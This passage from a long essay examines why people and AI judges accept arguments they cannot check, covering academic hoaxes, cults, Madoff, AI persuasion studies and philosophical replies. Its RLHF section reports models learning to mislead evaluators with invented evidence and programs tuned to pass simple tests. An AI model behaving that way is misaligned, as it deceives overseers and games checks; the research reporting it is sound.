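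The editors could not have judged the passages on quantum gravity themselves, but anyone who remembers school geometry can see that something is wrong with the remark about π. The journal did not use outside referees at the time, and the editors asked no physicist to read the article. They later said they had found it clumsy and had asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and many of the footnotes, which he refused to do. They were preparing a special issue on disputes about science and were glad to have a physicist on their side. The article also cited people connected with the journal.

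So complexity was only one of several reasons for the mistake. Sokal was a professor of physics, which gave the editors a genuine reason to trust him, and they also liked his conclusion. He later wrote that little followed from the article's publication beyond the failings of one journal's editors.

The Bogdanov papers are harder to explain away, because the people who approved them did know physics. Igor and Grichka Bogdanov were French twins who had presented science programmes on television. Around 2000 they earned doctorates and published several papers about the origin of the universe in journals including *Classical and Quantum Gravity* and *Annals of Physics*. In 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that the papers were a hoax like Sokal's. The twins always insisted that the work was serious.

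Many of the physicists who then read the papers closely thought they made no sense. The editorial board of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* agreed that the journal should not have published the one it did. Roman Jackiw, a physicist at MIT who had approved Igor's thesis, told reporters that the ideas could possibly make sense and that the work showed some originality and familiarity with the jargon, which was all he asked.

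A referee could check that the terms were real and that each belonged to roughly the right branch of mathematics. Checking whether they formed an argument took much more work, especially because the papers drew on several specialities that few people know equally well. Referees are usually unpaid and have perhaps a few hours. They also tend to assume that the author means something, which can lead them to fill many gaps without noticing. A referee who misses a leap in the argument for either reason is not necessarily bad at spotting them.

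Other physicists identified the problem, and did so fairly quickly once they had a reason to look. So although theoretical physicists are about as practised in abstract reasoning as anybody, this case is not clear evidence that abstract reasoners are easy to mislead.

Trusting an author's credentials or a journal's reputation can also be reasonable. Neil Levy (2023) argues that knowing who wrote an argument or where it appeared can legitimately affect a reader's attitude, which can legitimately affect how good the argument seems. If most difficult passages in good journals are meaningful, reading them charitably is usually worth the effort, although it also makes the occasional meaningless passage look better than it is.

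### Philosophers and difficult prose

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks some of his colleagues benefit from this sort of effort. In *Obfuscatory Philosophy as Intellectual Authoritarianism and Cowardice*, which he published in 2011 and later revised, he argues that philosophy consists of the sentences on the page. If those sentences are unclear, so is the philosophy, and saying that Kant or Hegel had profound thoughts behind them doesn't help.

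He describes how obscurity can help a writer whom readers already take seriously. It intimidates them, which gives the writer undeserved authority. It attracts those who enjoy puzzles, so they spend more time on the ideas than the ideas deserve. And it protects the writer from critics, because defenders of a view with no definite form can blame any objection on misreading.

Besides hiding an unwarranted leap, obscurity can protect an argument from a critic who suspects one, because the critic must first show that the author made that leap. In a clear argument, finding the faulty step is enough to refute it. Even Aquinas's Third Way has survived for centuries partly because defenders answer each charge of a quantifier shift with another reading of the text.

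Schwitzgebel doubts that many philosophers set out to be obscure. He suggests that readers may train them to be, by praising foggy writing that hints at depth and dismissing or refuting clear writing. A writer could keep getting better at evading criticism while sincerely trying to express difficult thoughts.

He does not count how often this happens in his essay, and he starts from his own judgement that the obscurity is unnecessary. In *In Defence of Obfuscation*, Mette Leonard Høeg (2023) disputes the assumption that clarity in moral philosophy is always good and obscurity always bad. She argues that prizing clarity can lead philosophers to misrepresent what good thinking is like, and that obscure writing need not be imprecise. Someone unsure what they owe a dying parent might write more truthfully in a hesitant, unresolved passage than in a numbered argument.

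That seems right about some moral experience, but it is a defence only of writing that helps readers see or feel something. When a writer wants readers to accept a conclusion for the reasons given, the readers need to know what those reasons are. One rough test is to ask several of the writer's admirers, separately, to state the argument. If they all give much the same one, the prose was hard to read but did convey an argument.

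### Groups that act on arguments

Scott Alexander and Phil Goetz worried about people who readily act on arguments. The rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better, calls this habit "taking ideas seriously" and considers it a virtue. Perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs have come out of the community.

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 investigation, Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups. Brennan belongs to the rationalist community and knew several of the interviewees personally. The best-known group, nicknamed the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. Another, Leverage Research, developed its own theory of psychology, and some of its researchers came to believe in demons. A third, Black Lotus, was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members accused its leader of abuse.

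Academics who study such groups often treat the beliefs as excuses and attribute what happened to isolation, exhaustion and manipulation. Most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs were central in their case. Brennan agrees that this was true of the Zizians. For years before the violence, they argued for an unusual version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which one should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of murdering a witness against members of the group seems to have had little contact with its leader beyond reading her blog. If so, nobody was in a position to isolate him or deprive him of sleep.

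Brennan admits that this part is speculative, because the Zizians have no former members to interview. Former members of other groups may also prefer to remember that they followed an argument to its conclusion, because that is more flattering than having had nowhere else to live.

The interviews contain plenty of evidence for the other causes. Leverage gave its researchers housing, meals, transport and a social life, and some found themselves helpless after leaving. Many people in the troubled groups were poor, unwell or estranged from their families. One of Brennan's sources thought people had very different experiences of the same group partly because some felt secure enough to push back or leave.

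When a follower objected to his behaviour, the leader of Black Lotus asked several others to speak to the objector. If three told him he was in the wrong and the fourth took his side, he sent only the fourth. If each follower independently had a 30% chance of siding with him, he would find at least one supporter in a group of four 76% of the time. He was selecting people the way a persuader with many tries selects arguments.

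Authority mattered even among people who prided themselves on thinking independently. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Someone who has stopped trusting ordinary experts, and suspects they can't do better alone, may look for a cleverer guide.

Comparing similar groups is more informative than any single story. At Leverage, research groups with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal. Groups that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds did much worse, though they belonged to the same organisation and shared its theory. Benton House, an early rationalist group house, also attracted lonely, unemployed people who thought the future of humanity depended on them. One of them, Mike Blume, learned to program there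 and became less depressed. He had the same serious beliefs and was just as vulnerable, so neither is enough to ruin a group.

People chose which groups to join, and those drawn to ten-hour conversations about feelings may have differed from the start. Still, the pattern makes sense, because programmers can see when a program doesn't run, but people can discuss a theory about a friend's hidden motives indefinitely without finding out that it's wrong. Brennan thinks contact with the outside world kept the better groups from drifting.

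Some of the arguments in these groups were short. The Black Lotus leader persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that the benefit to the world would be so enormous that they should spend whatever time and money it took to help him. That argument has about two steps and is easy to follow. Its weakness is the premise that he was a genius, which nobody could test. The promised benefit was so large that even a slight chance that the premise was true seemed worth a great sacrifice.

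At Leverage, "demons" began as a metaphor for ideas that pass unconsciously between people and later became a literal belief for many researchers. This looks more like a word gradually changing its meaning than an unnoticed error in an argument. The Zizians' decision theory is the case that comes closest to a chain of abstract reasoning leading people to do harm, but Brennan had fewer witnesses for it than for any other case. Brennan nevertheless advises people to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is all right.

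Acting on unusual conclusions also had good results. Brennan notes that rationalists took covid seriously while others were dismissing it, and were among the first to warn about the risks of AI. One interviewee suspected that rationalist groups were only "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other groups, and did not go wrong more often.

### A simple number that fooled investors

Bernard Madoff's clients had to follow almost no reasoning to fall for his fraud. For years he, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, reported returns of around 10% a year with hardly a losing month. When the FBI arrested him in December 2008, his clients' statements showed roughly $65 billion that did not exist. He had been paying withdrawals out of other clients' deposits.

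A steady 10% return is a very concrete claim, and clients had what looked like a good way to check it: they asked for some of their money, and it arrived. This check of the conclusion succeeded repeatedly until the financial crisis led too many people to ask for their money at once.

Outsiders needed analysis to detect the fraud. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm, tried to reproduce Madoff's returns around 2000 and couldn't. Madoff said he bought shares in large companies and smoothed the results with options, contracts that limit gains and losses. That strategy should still lose money in some months when the market falls. If an honest version lost money in one month out of four, the chance of two years without a losing month would be about one in a thousand. Markopolos also calculated that too few of the relevant options existed for a fund of Madoff's size. He warned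 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for years, without success.

In this case the person practised in abstract reasoning was not taken in, and the familiar, concrete fact misled people. The case is mixed, though, because clients also trusted Madoff because of his reputation and recommendations from their own friends, and the strategy's technical name, "split-strike conversion", may have discouraged questions. The fraud could also have been caught without mathematics. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency's examiners had never properly confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent party, and doing so would have shown that the trades had not taken place.

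### Which cases people hear about

Madoff, Sokal and the Zizians are famous because someone was persuaded and the truth later came out. Suppose 100 fraudsters use complex arguments, 100 use simple false figures, and both groups are equally persuasive. If investigators expose 20 of the complex frauds and 60 of the simple ones, the public record will contain three times as many simple frauds, and complexity will look much less dangerous than it is. Complexity can also look more dangerous than it is, if journalists prefer to cover murders that have a philosophy behind them.

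Famous cases also leave out editors who rejected a parody and referees who correctly accepted a baffling paper. Without them, we can't calculate the likelihood ratio, which compares how often correct and incorrect complex arguments convince people. Surveys of fraud victims can have the same gap.

The market records avoid much of this problem. The European database includes products whether they did well or badly, and the Brazilian regulator recorded every sale. But the researchers know only what people bought and what it earned, not what the buyers thought they were buying. A bank could find this out cheaply by asking each customer, before they sign, how much they would get back if the index fell by a third.

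## Experiments with AI systems as persuaders and as judges

A conversation with a chatbot leaves a complete transcript, so researchers can check every claim in it, whereas sales records can't show what a buyer understood. Researchers can also use an AI system as the judge and show it the same wrong answer with and without an explanation.

A listener may accept a bad argument from an AI system for three reasons, which these experiments often don't separate. For example, a chatbot arguing that an old bridge is safe may cite an inspection report that doesn't exist, write so fluently that the listener takes it for an expert, or give a forty-step calculation with a mistake in step 23. The calculation most clearly exceeds what a listener can check, but false facts can too, because looking up one report takes a few minutes and a chatbot can cite ten in one message.

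### Many claims, more of them false

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4.5, then among the most advanced. In each conversation, the model tried to persuade the participant of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

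Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than supplying facts. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested.

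About 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, or about seven inaccurate claims, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% over all set-ups, or about one. If those conversations also lasted nine minutes, the listener heard a new claim every 24 seconds.

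The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. A large model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also added no persuasive effect after controlling for the total number of claims.

These results have two possible explanations. The claims may have persuaded people by informing them, since someone who learns ten true things about rent control has a good reason to change their mind. Or they may have persuaded people because nobody can check ten claims in a few minutes, in which case false claims should work as well as true ones.

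### Slowing the AI down

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. They were also much faster, so the researchers tested a version limited to human length and speed.

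| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Debaters, after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Debaters, before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It presumably still wrote fluently, so fluency alone can't explain the unrestricted AI's advantage. Confident wording doesn't explain it either, since the unrestricted AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges.

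The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The shorter messages held more claims per hundred words, roughly 3.4 compared with 1.9, so the total amount of information seems to have mattered rather than its density.

Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and just as strongly associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, which looks like overload that listeners didn't notice.

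This is good evidence that people didn't verify what they heard, but it doesn't show that the number of claims stopped them. They might have been unable to tell whether a statistic about immigration was false even if they had heard only one instead of 37. To show that the number mattered, we would need to know whether people catch a larger share of the false claims when they hear fewer claims. Slowing the AI down came close to testing this, but it changed both the number of claims and the time people had to think about each one.

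Hackenburg and colleagues do not establish why messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. People might also treat the number of claims as a cue that the case is strong.

Two-route theories of persuasion predict that opinions formed without much thought will fade quickly. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders', which counts slightly against the idea that the AI had overwhelmed people, but effects this close to zero are hard to compare.

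The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. The more knowledgeable people may have been better able to check the claims, or they may have had less to learn, so the result fits both explanations.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models on human ratings, so that the models learn to give answers people approve of. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, this rewards answers that merely look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods, in which nobody intends to produce a misleading model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

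The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they tried two sources of ratings, one specific to the task and the other a large public collection of people's preferences between chatbots. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

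| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became barely more correct, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, evaluators made more mistakes after training than they would have by guessing at random.

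The reading passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or perhaps 3,800 words. At 250 words a minute, a person can read only about a fifth of that in three minutes, so the evaluators could hardly check an answer against the whole passage. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers contained convincing invented evidence, were more consistent than before training, and sometimes included subtle causal errors. So all three possible causes were present at once.

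The programming results are easier to interpret because invented statistics can't explain them. After training, the incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer parts that a reader could check separately. Evaluators found them hard to read and relied on running a few tests, which the programs often passed. They spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training (558 seconds compared with 540) but made more mistakes.

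But complexity alone does not explain this effect. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, to imitate how their evaluators worked. The programs may have fooled people mainly because the model had learned to pass simple tests, and they might have done so even if they had been easy to read.

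When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. But Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its written solutions harder to follow. They then trained the model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and people with little time also became better at checking them. This is some of the most direct evidence that the way a model writes out its reasoning affects whether people can catch its mistakes.

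*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found approval and misleading language rising together. After training on feedback, more than 80% of responses received a perfect rating, up from a lower share before, while vague wording, empty rhetoric, unsupported claims and selective use of true statements all became more common. These results cover only what the models wrote, so they don't show how much of the misleading language a careful evaluator would have caught.

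### Adding an opponent

Akbir Khan and colleagues got more encouraging results with the same collection of reading questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI systems that had read the passage argued for different answers in front of a judge who hadn't. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. For AI judges the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

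Wen's evaluators had the passage in front of them but did much worse than Khan's judges. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and questions, but Khan's judges had the advantages of hearing an opponent, having no time limit, and having a tool that marked whether each quotation appeared in the passage. Because the tool identified made-up quotations, the judges could concentrate on what the real ones showed.

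Khan's judges lacked information, whereas a judge facing an argument that is too long or technical has all the information but can't work through it. The second situation produced obfuscated arguments in the human debates of 2020. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in 2024, with weaker AI systems judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When they lacked the text, they also did better with debate than when answering alone. In tasks such as mathematics, where the judge could see the whole problem, the results were mixed. The evidence that debate helps is therefore much stronger for judges who are missing facts than for judges who can't follow the reasoning.

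### AI judges that read the reasoning

AI systems now do much of the grading of other AI systems. They are useful experimental subjects because a researcher can have them judge an answer alone and then the same answer with its reasoning attached. They are imperfect substitutes for people, since even a weak model was trained on more text than any human novice has read.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) did this with ten judges in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. One test used 500 factual questions that a small model had answered, mostly wrongly. The table shows results for three of the judges, with the likelihood ratio of an acceptance in the last column.

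| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Likelihood ratio, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 2.0 → 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 3.2 → 7.4 |

The same reasoning made the weak judge nearly useless and the strong ones more discerning, though the strong ones also rejected many more right answers. This fits the idea that ability protects people from bad arguments. But when DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning, every judge became more willing to accept wrong answers.

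A weak judge can also seem to improve by becoming less careful. On a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of the answers were right. Seeing the reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B as a judge from 75% to 95%, but only because it then accepted 99% of all answers. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 40% to 87%.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made nearly all the judges more likely to reject an answer. Inserting false facts instead made rejection more likely still, so both the flow of the reasoning and its facts mattered. The irrelevant facts also made the reasoning longer, so length alone did not persuade the judges.

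### Explanations for a picture

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer. In principle, the judges could check the answer against the picture. The researchers changed only the explanation that accompanied the answer.

The judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, and 30% when they saw a plain one. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques had almost exactly the same effect as plain ones, and the explanations with the most rhetoric were no more misleading than those with the least.

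Two controls help explain why. A generic explanation that gave no support for the answer made judges slightly more likely to reject the answer. An explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to reject it, even when the answer was right. So the judges read explanations closely enough to notice whether they supported the answer, and weren't just impressed by technical vocabulary or the presence of an explanation. But they often didn't check the explanation properly against the picture.

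The judges also rejected fewer right answers when they saw a plain explanation (13%) than when they saw none (23%). On average, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. They mostly became easier to convince, much as people do when a conclusion is believable. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

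Complexity can't explain most of this. On a set of easy questions, the judges gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked directly. Yet they rejected only 77% of wrong answers that came with a persuasive explanation, compared with 84% of those that didn't. They were able to check these answers but didn't always do so. People may also fail to check explanations that are short and clear, in which case some failures that look like overload have a different cause.

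### Advocates in hard legal cases

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied AI judges that are given arguments from both sides. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, decided who should win.

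Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either party, so each should have won about half the time if argument quality made no difference. The stronger advocates won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The best advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time against the worst.

GPT-5-nano, a small model, seemed to be one of the hardest judges to sway when it did little reasoning before answering. But swapping the order of the two sides changed its decision 58% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. And when it was given only an argument against its own earlier decision, it switched sides in 82% of cases. Better advocates had little effect on it because it couldn't tell which advocate was better. People who seem immune to clever arguments may also be unable to tell which argument is better.

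The substance of the arguments seems to have mattered. Advocates that received a summary of the arguments from the real case beat otherwise identical advocates that didn't in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Among the judges, Gemini 3 Pro tended to side with the advocate that made fewer points, while the smaller Qwen models tended to side with the one that made more. If that pattern holds elsewhere, making more claims may work best on the judges least able to check them. But the advocates chose how many points to make, and those with strong cases may have needed fewer.

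Nobody can say how often these judges were misled, because the cases had no agreed right answer. Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

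## What a listener can do when an argument cannot be checked

Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that nothing moves. To cross a room, a person must first get halfway, then cover half of what remains, and so on forever, and nobody can finish an endless series of tasks. Most people who hear this argument can't say which step is wrong, but they still believe in motion, and hardly anyone would call them unreasonable.

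The philosopher Jeremy Fantl thinks people may treat some arguments about much more controversial subjects in the same way. In his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), he says someone is open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to become less confident in their own view when they have spent time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. He thinks people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded in this sense. If they know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy, a clever argument that he was following orders shouldn't make them less confident.

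Fantl (2024) summarises his case in three steps in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*. People can know something even when they can't find a flaw in an argument against it. They should act on what they know, as someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it. And an argument's being misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it. So people who know that a conclusion is false also know that any arguments for it are misleading, and should disregard those arguments.

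The first step is the controversial one. Gregory Stoutenburg, reviewing the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, explains that Fantl relies on it being unsurprising when an amateur fails to find a flaw. Someone with no statistics who reads a statistical argument for telepathy would expect to find no flaw whether or not there was one, so finding none is very weak evidence that the argument is sound (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). It is stronger evidence when a statistician finds none. Fantl concludes that it can be easier for an amateur than for an expert to keep knowing something despite such an argument.

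Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees with Fantl that people can reject an article by tobacco-funded scientists without finding the mistake in it, but he thinks this is because they know what most experts believe and who paid for the article. Fantl also lets amateurs rely on a sense that something is obvious, and Ballantyne objects that this sense is reliable only in people who have seen enough of the relevant facts. He adds that an expert who found no flaw would have to change their mind a little, and an amateur might wonder why not having studied should excuse them from doing the same. Fantl replies that the amateur could just as well expect an expert to find the flaw. If the amateur learns that an expert has failed to find it, they may no longer know what they thought they knew.

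Fantl seems right about the expert and Ballantyne about obviousness. But even weak reasons to doubt should count, because they can add up. If ten independent arguments each had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, together they would multiply the odds of their conclusion by about 2.6, and someone who disregarded them one at a time would miss the combined effect.

The main difficulty with Fantl's rule is that it works only for people who really know. He compares it to the rule that it is safe to fire an empty gun, which is true but doesn't help someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty. If two people who disagree about Oswald both follow Fantl's rule, at least one of them is following it by mistake.

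### Moore's hands

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore used a similar strategy for a much smaller set of beliefs. To answer philosophers who doubted that anything exists outside the mind, he held up one hand and then the other. He called this a rigorous proof because the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise to be true, and the conclusion followed from it (reprinted in *Philosophical Papers*, 1962).

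Critics said Moore was assuming what he had to prove. Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, replies that Moore was comparing how plausible two claims are. J. M. E. McTaggart had argued that time is unreal, which would mean that Moore had not eaten breakfast before lunch. But Moore remembered doing so, whereas McTaggart's argument depended on an abstract premise about what kind of property being past or future is. Moore could reasonably be surer that he had eaten breakfast before lunch than that this premise was true. He could therefore reject the argument without deciding which premise was false, or even knowing exactly what the premises were.

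This makes the strategy useful even to listeners who cannot follow the argument at all, but they need good grounds of their own for the plain fact, and the argument's conclusion must actually contradict it. (Scholars dispute whether McTaggart's conclusion did.) The premises must also have little support beyond seeming true. Lycan accepts that astronomers were entitled to reject the common-sense belief that the Earth stands still, because they had evidence. On a question such as whether there was ever a time when nothing existed, most listeners have no plain fact to appeal to.

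The philosopher Barry Stroud gave an example in which a reply like Moore's fails. An apprentice detective gets a list of everyone in a country house from the dead duke's secretary, eliminates every name but the butler's, and announces that the butler did it. His master points out that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice can't answer, "You're wrong, because I know the butler did it." Lycan says this differs from Moore's case because the apprentice made an obvious mistake in trusting the secretary. That seems right, so listeners can keep believing a plain fact when an argument merely implies that it is false, but not when the argument reveals a particular gap in how they came to believe it.

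Lycan's comparison needs a correction for long arguments. He asks which is least plausible, one of the premises or the denial of the conclusion, but the denial has to be compared with all the premises together. Suppose someone is 65% sure that a bridge is safe and hears a valid argument from ten independent premises that it isn't. Each premise is 90% likely to be true, so the safety of the bridge is the least certain of the eleven claims. But the chance that all ten premises are true is only about 35%, so the listener can consistently remain 65% sure. Longer arguments usually make it easier to keep the original belief, because their premises are less likely to all be true.

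### Refusing a true conclusion

If an argument is valid, anyone who rejects its conclusion can infer that a premise is false. Gwern's *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects arguments that people have turned around in this way, and includes a pair of examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If some fraction multiplied by itself gave 2, some whole number would be both even and odd, so mathematicians conclude that there is no such fraction. A number that gives −1 when multiplied by itself would be neither positive, negative nor zero. This sounds just as absurd, but mathematicians accepted the number, and engineers now use it to analyse alternating current.

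Whether to accept the conclusion of either argument depends on how well people can support the belief it contradicts, rather than on the argument's form. Anyone can prove that no whole number is both even and odd, but the belief that every number is positive, negative or zero was only a generalisation from the numbers people already had. Someone about to reject a strange conclusion can ask whether the belief it contradicts can be proved or is only a generalisation from familiar cases.

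Gwern also warns that the strategy can be used to justify fanaticism. According to Thomas Nagel, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga compares a Christian's faith to an innocent person's memory of not committing a crime, despite convincing evidence of guilt. But members of any religion or cult could say the same about their beliefs.

Lycan hopes to limit the damage by letting science, but not philosophy, correct common sense. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues that scientific arguments also rest on philosophical assumptions, such as those about when a simpler theory is more likely to be true. If those assumptions are strong enough to help overturn common sense, equally strong ones could overturn it in a purely philosophical argument. This is a good objection to a general ban on philosophical arguments, but it doesn't show that any particular argument has premises that strong.

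People who refuse to accept an argument should also remember that they haven't shown where it fails. In a passage Gwern quotes, Gary Drescher distinguishes countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, which means finding the bad step or false premise. Moore only countered, and two people who only counter each other can argue forever.

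### A fraudster who distrusts complicated arguments

Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) is a dialogue about how people can exploit distrust of complexity. A spokesman for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated tells an audience that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money after two years. He says that critics rely on elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives and finances, whereas he relies on observation. He concludes that virtuous sceptics should expect the next investors to get 144% as well.

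A character called the Epistemologist replies that nobody has observed the next two years, so the spokesman also needs a theory that connects the past to the future. Two theories fit the payments equally well. Either Bankman earns 20% a year, or he pays early investors with later investors' money to attract more. Knowledge of how the world works can help the audience choose between them, since steady 20% returns are very hard to earn and frauds of this kind are fairly common. The spokesman also chose which facts to show the audience, and left out that some investors had never withdrawn their money.

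Extrapolation is sometimes sensible. If physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for a century, they should expect to measure it again next year, because they know of no hidden parts or motives that might change it. An investment company does have hidden parts and motives, so its past returns are a less reliable guide to its future ones. Yudkowsky advises people to argue about how the world probably is, and not to let anyone win just by calling the other side's reasoning too complicated.

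Fantl and Moore tell people to keep a belief they already have good grounds for, and the audience in the dialogue has no such grounds for trusting Bankman. The dialogue refutes a different rule, "believe whoever tells the simplest story". A listener who can't follow either side can keep their money in the bank. Besides, the winning argument in the dialogue is short, and almost anyone can understand why a swindler would pay the first customers.

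(Yudkowsky goes on to compare Bankman's record with the good behaviour of current AI systems, which he thinks says little about much more capable ones. A later reviewer of the dialogue could find nobody who had made the spokesman's argument about AI in 2024.)

For people who have already invested, doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose an investor has $10,000 with Bankman and hears a technical warning that they can't follow. They think there is a 20% chance that the scheme will collapse within a year and take everything, and an 80% chance that they will earn another $2,000. On average, staying in costs them $400:

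(0.8 × $2,000) − (0.2 × $10,000) = −$400

Listeners warned to withdraw their money should do so even if they think the warning is probably wrong. People can act on an argument while leaving their beliefs almost unchanged, and this makes sense when a small precaution could prevent a large loss. If a neighbour with nothing to sell gives a baffling explanation of why a boiler might leak carbon monoxide, it makes sense to buy an alarm. The same is true if the explanation comes from a heating salesman, though it may be better to buy the alarm from someone else.

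A persuader could use the same arithmetic to demand anything by inventing a big enough disaster, much as the leader of Black Lotus did with an enormous benefit. The arithmetic is safe only when listeners have their own evidence of how much they could lose and how likely that is. In Bankman's case, listeners know how much they invested and that such frauds happen.

Refusing to be persuaded is most reasonable when the listener has strong independent reasons for their current belief, the speaker would gain from changing it, and waiting would do little harm. A stranger's long proof that a pensioner should transfer her savings today meets all three conditions. It is hardest to defend refusing when the listener held the belief only out of habit, the speaker gains nothing, and the proposed action is small and reversible. If the proposed action is harmful and permanent, the listener should demand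 much better support for it than their own failure to find a mistake in the argument.

### Making an argument easier to check

A listener who can't check an argument can accept it, refuse to consider it, or try to turn it into something they can check. Researchers don't seem to have tested the simplest ways of doing the last of these on long persuasive arguments, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on related tasks.

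Asking for a concrete example can help with both kinds of overload. People who know they are lost get something they can follow, and people who think they have understood may notice a leap they missed. In the card experiments, students who failed with letters and numbers succeeded when the rule was about beer and drinking ages. But in the belief-bias experiments, familiar content made people accept bad arguments whose conclusions they liked. So listeners should look for their own example in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false, because a persuader will naturally offer one that supports the conclusion.

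Seeing the evidence in person can mislead people too. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes learning to scuba dive as a teenager to check a writer's claim that there were pyramids under the sea. He saw what looked like pyramids, and it took him years to learn enough geology to understand that natural processes can produce rocks that look very artificial. Until then he couldn't judge how often he would see such rocks if the claim was false.

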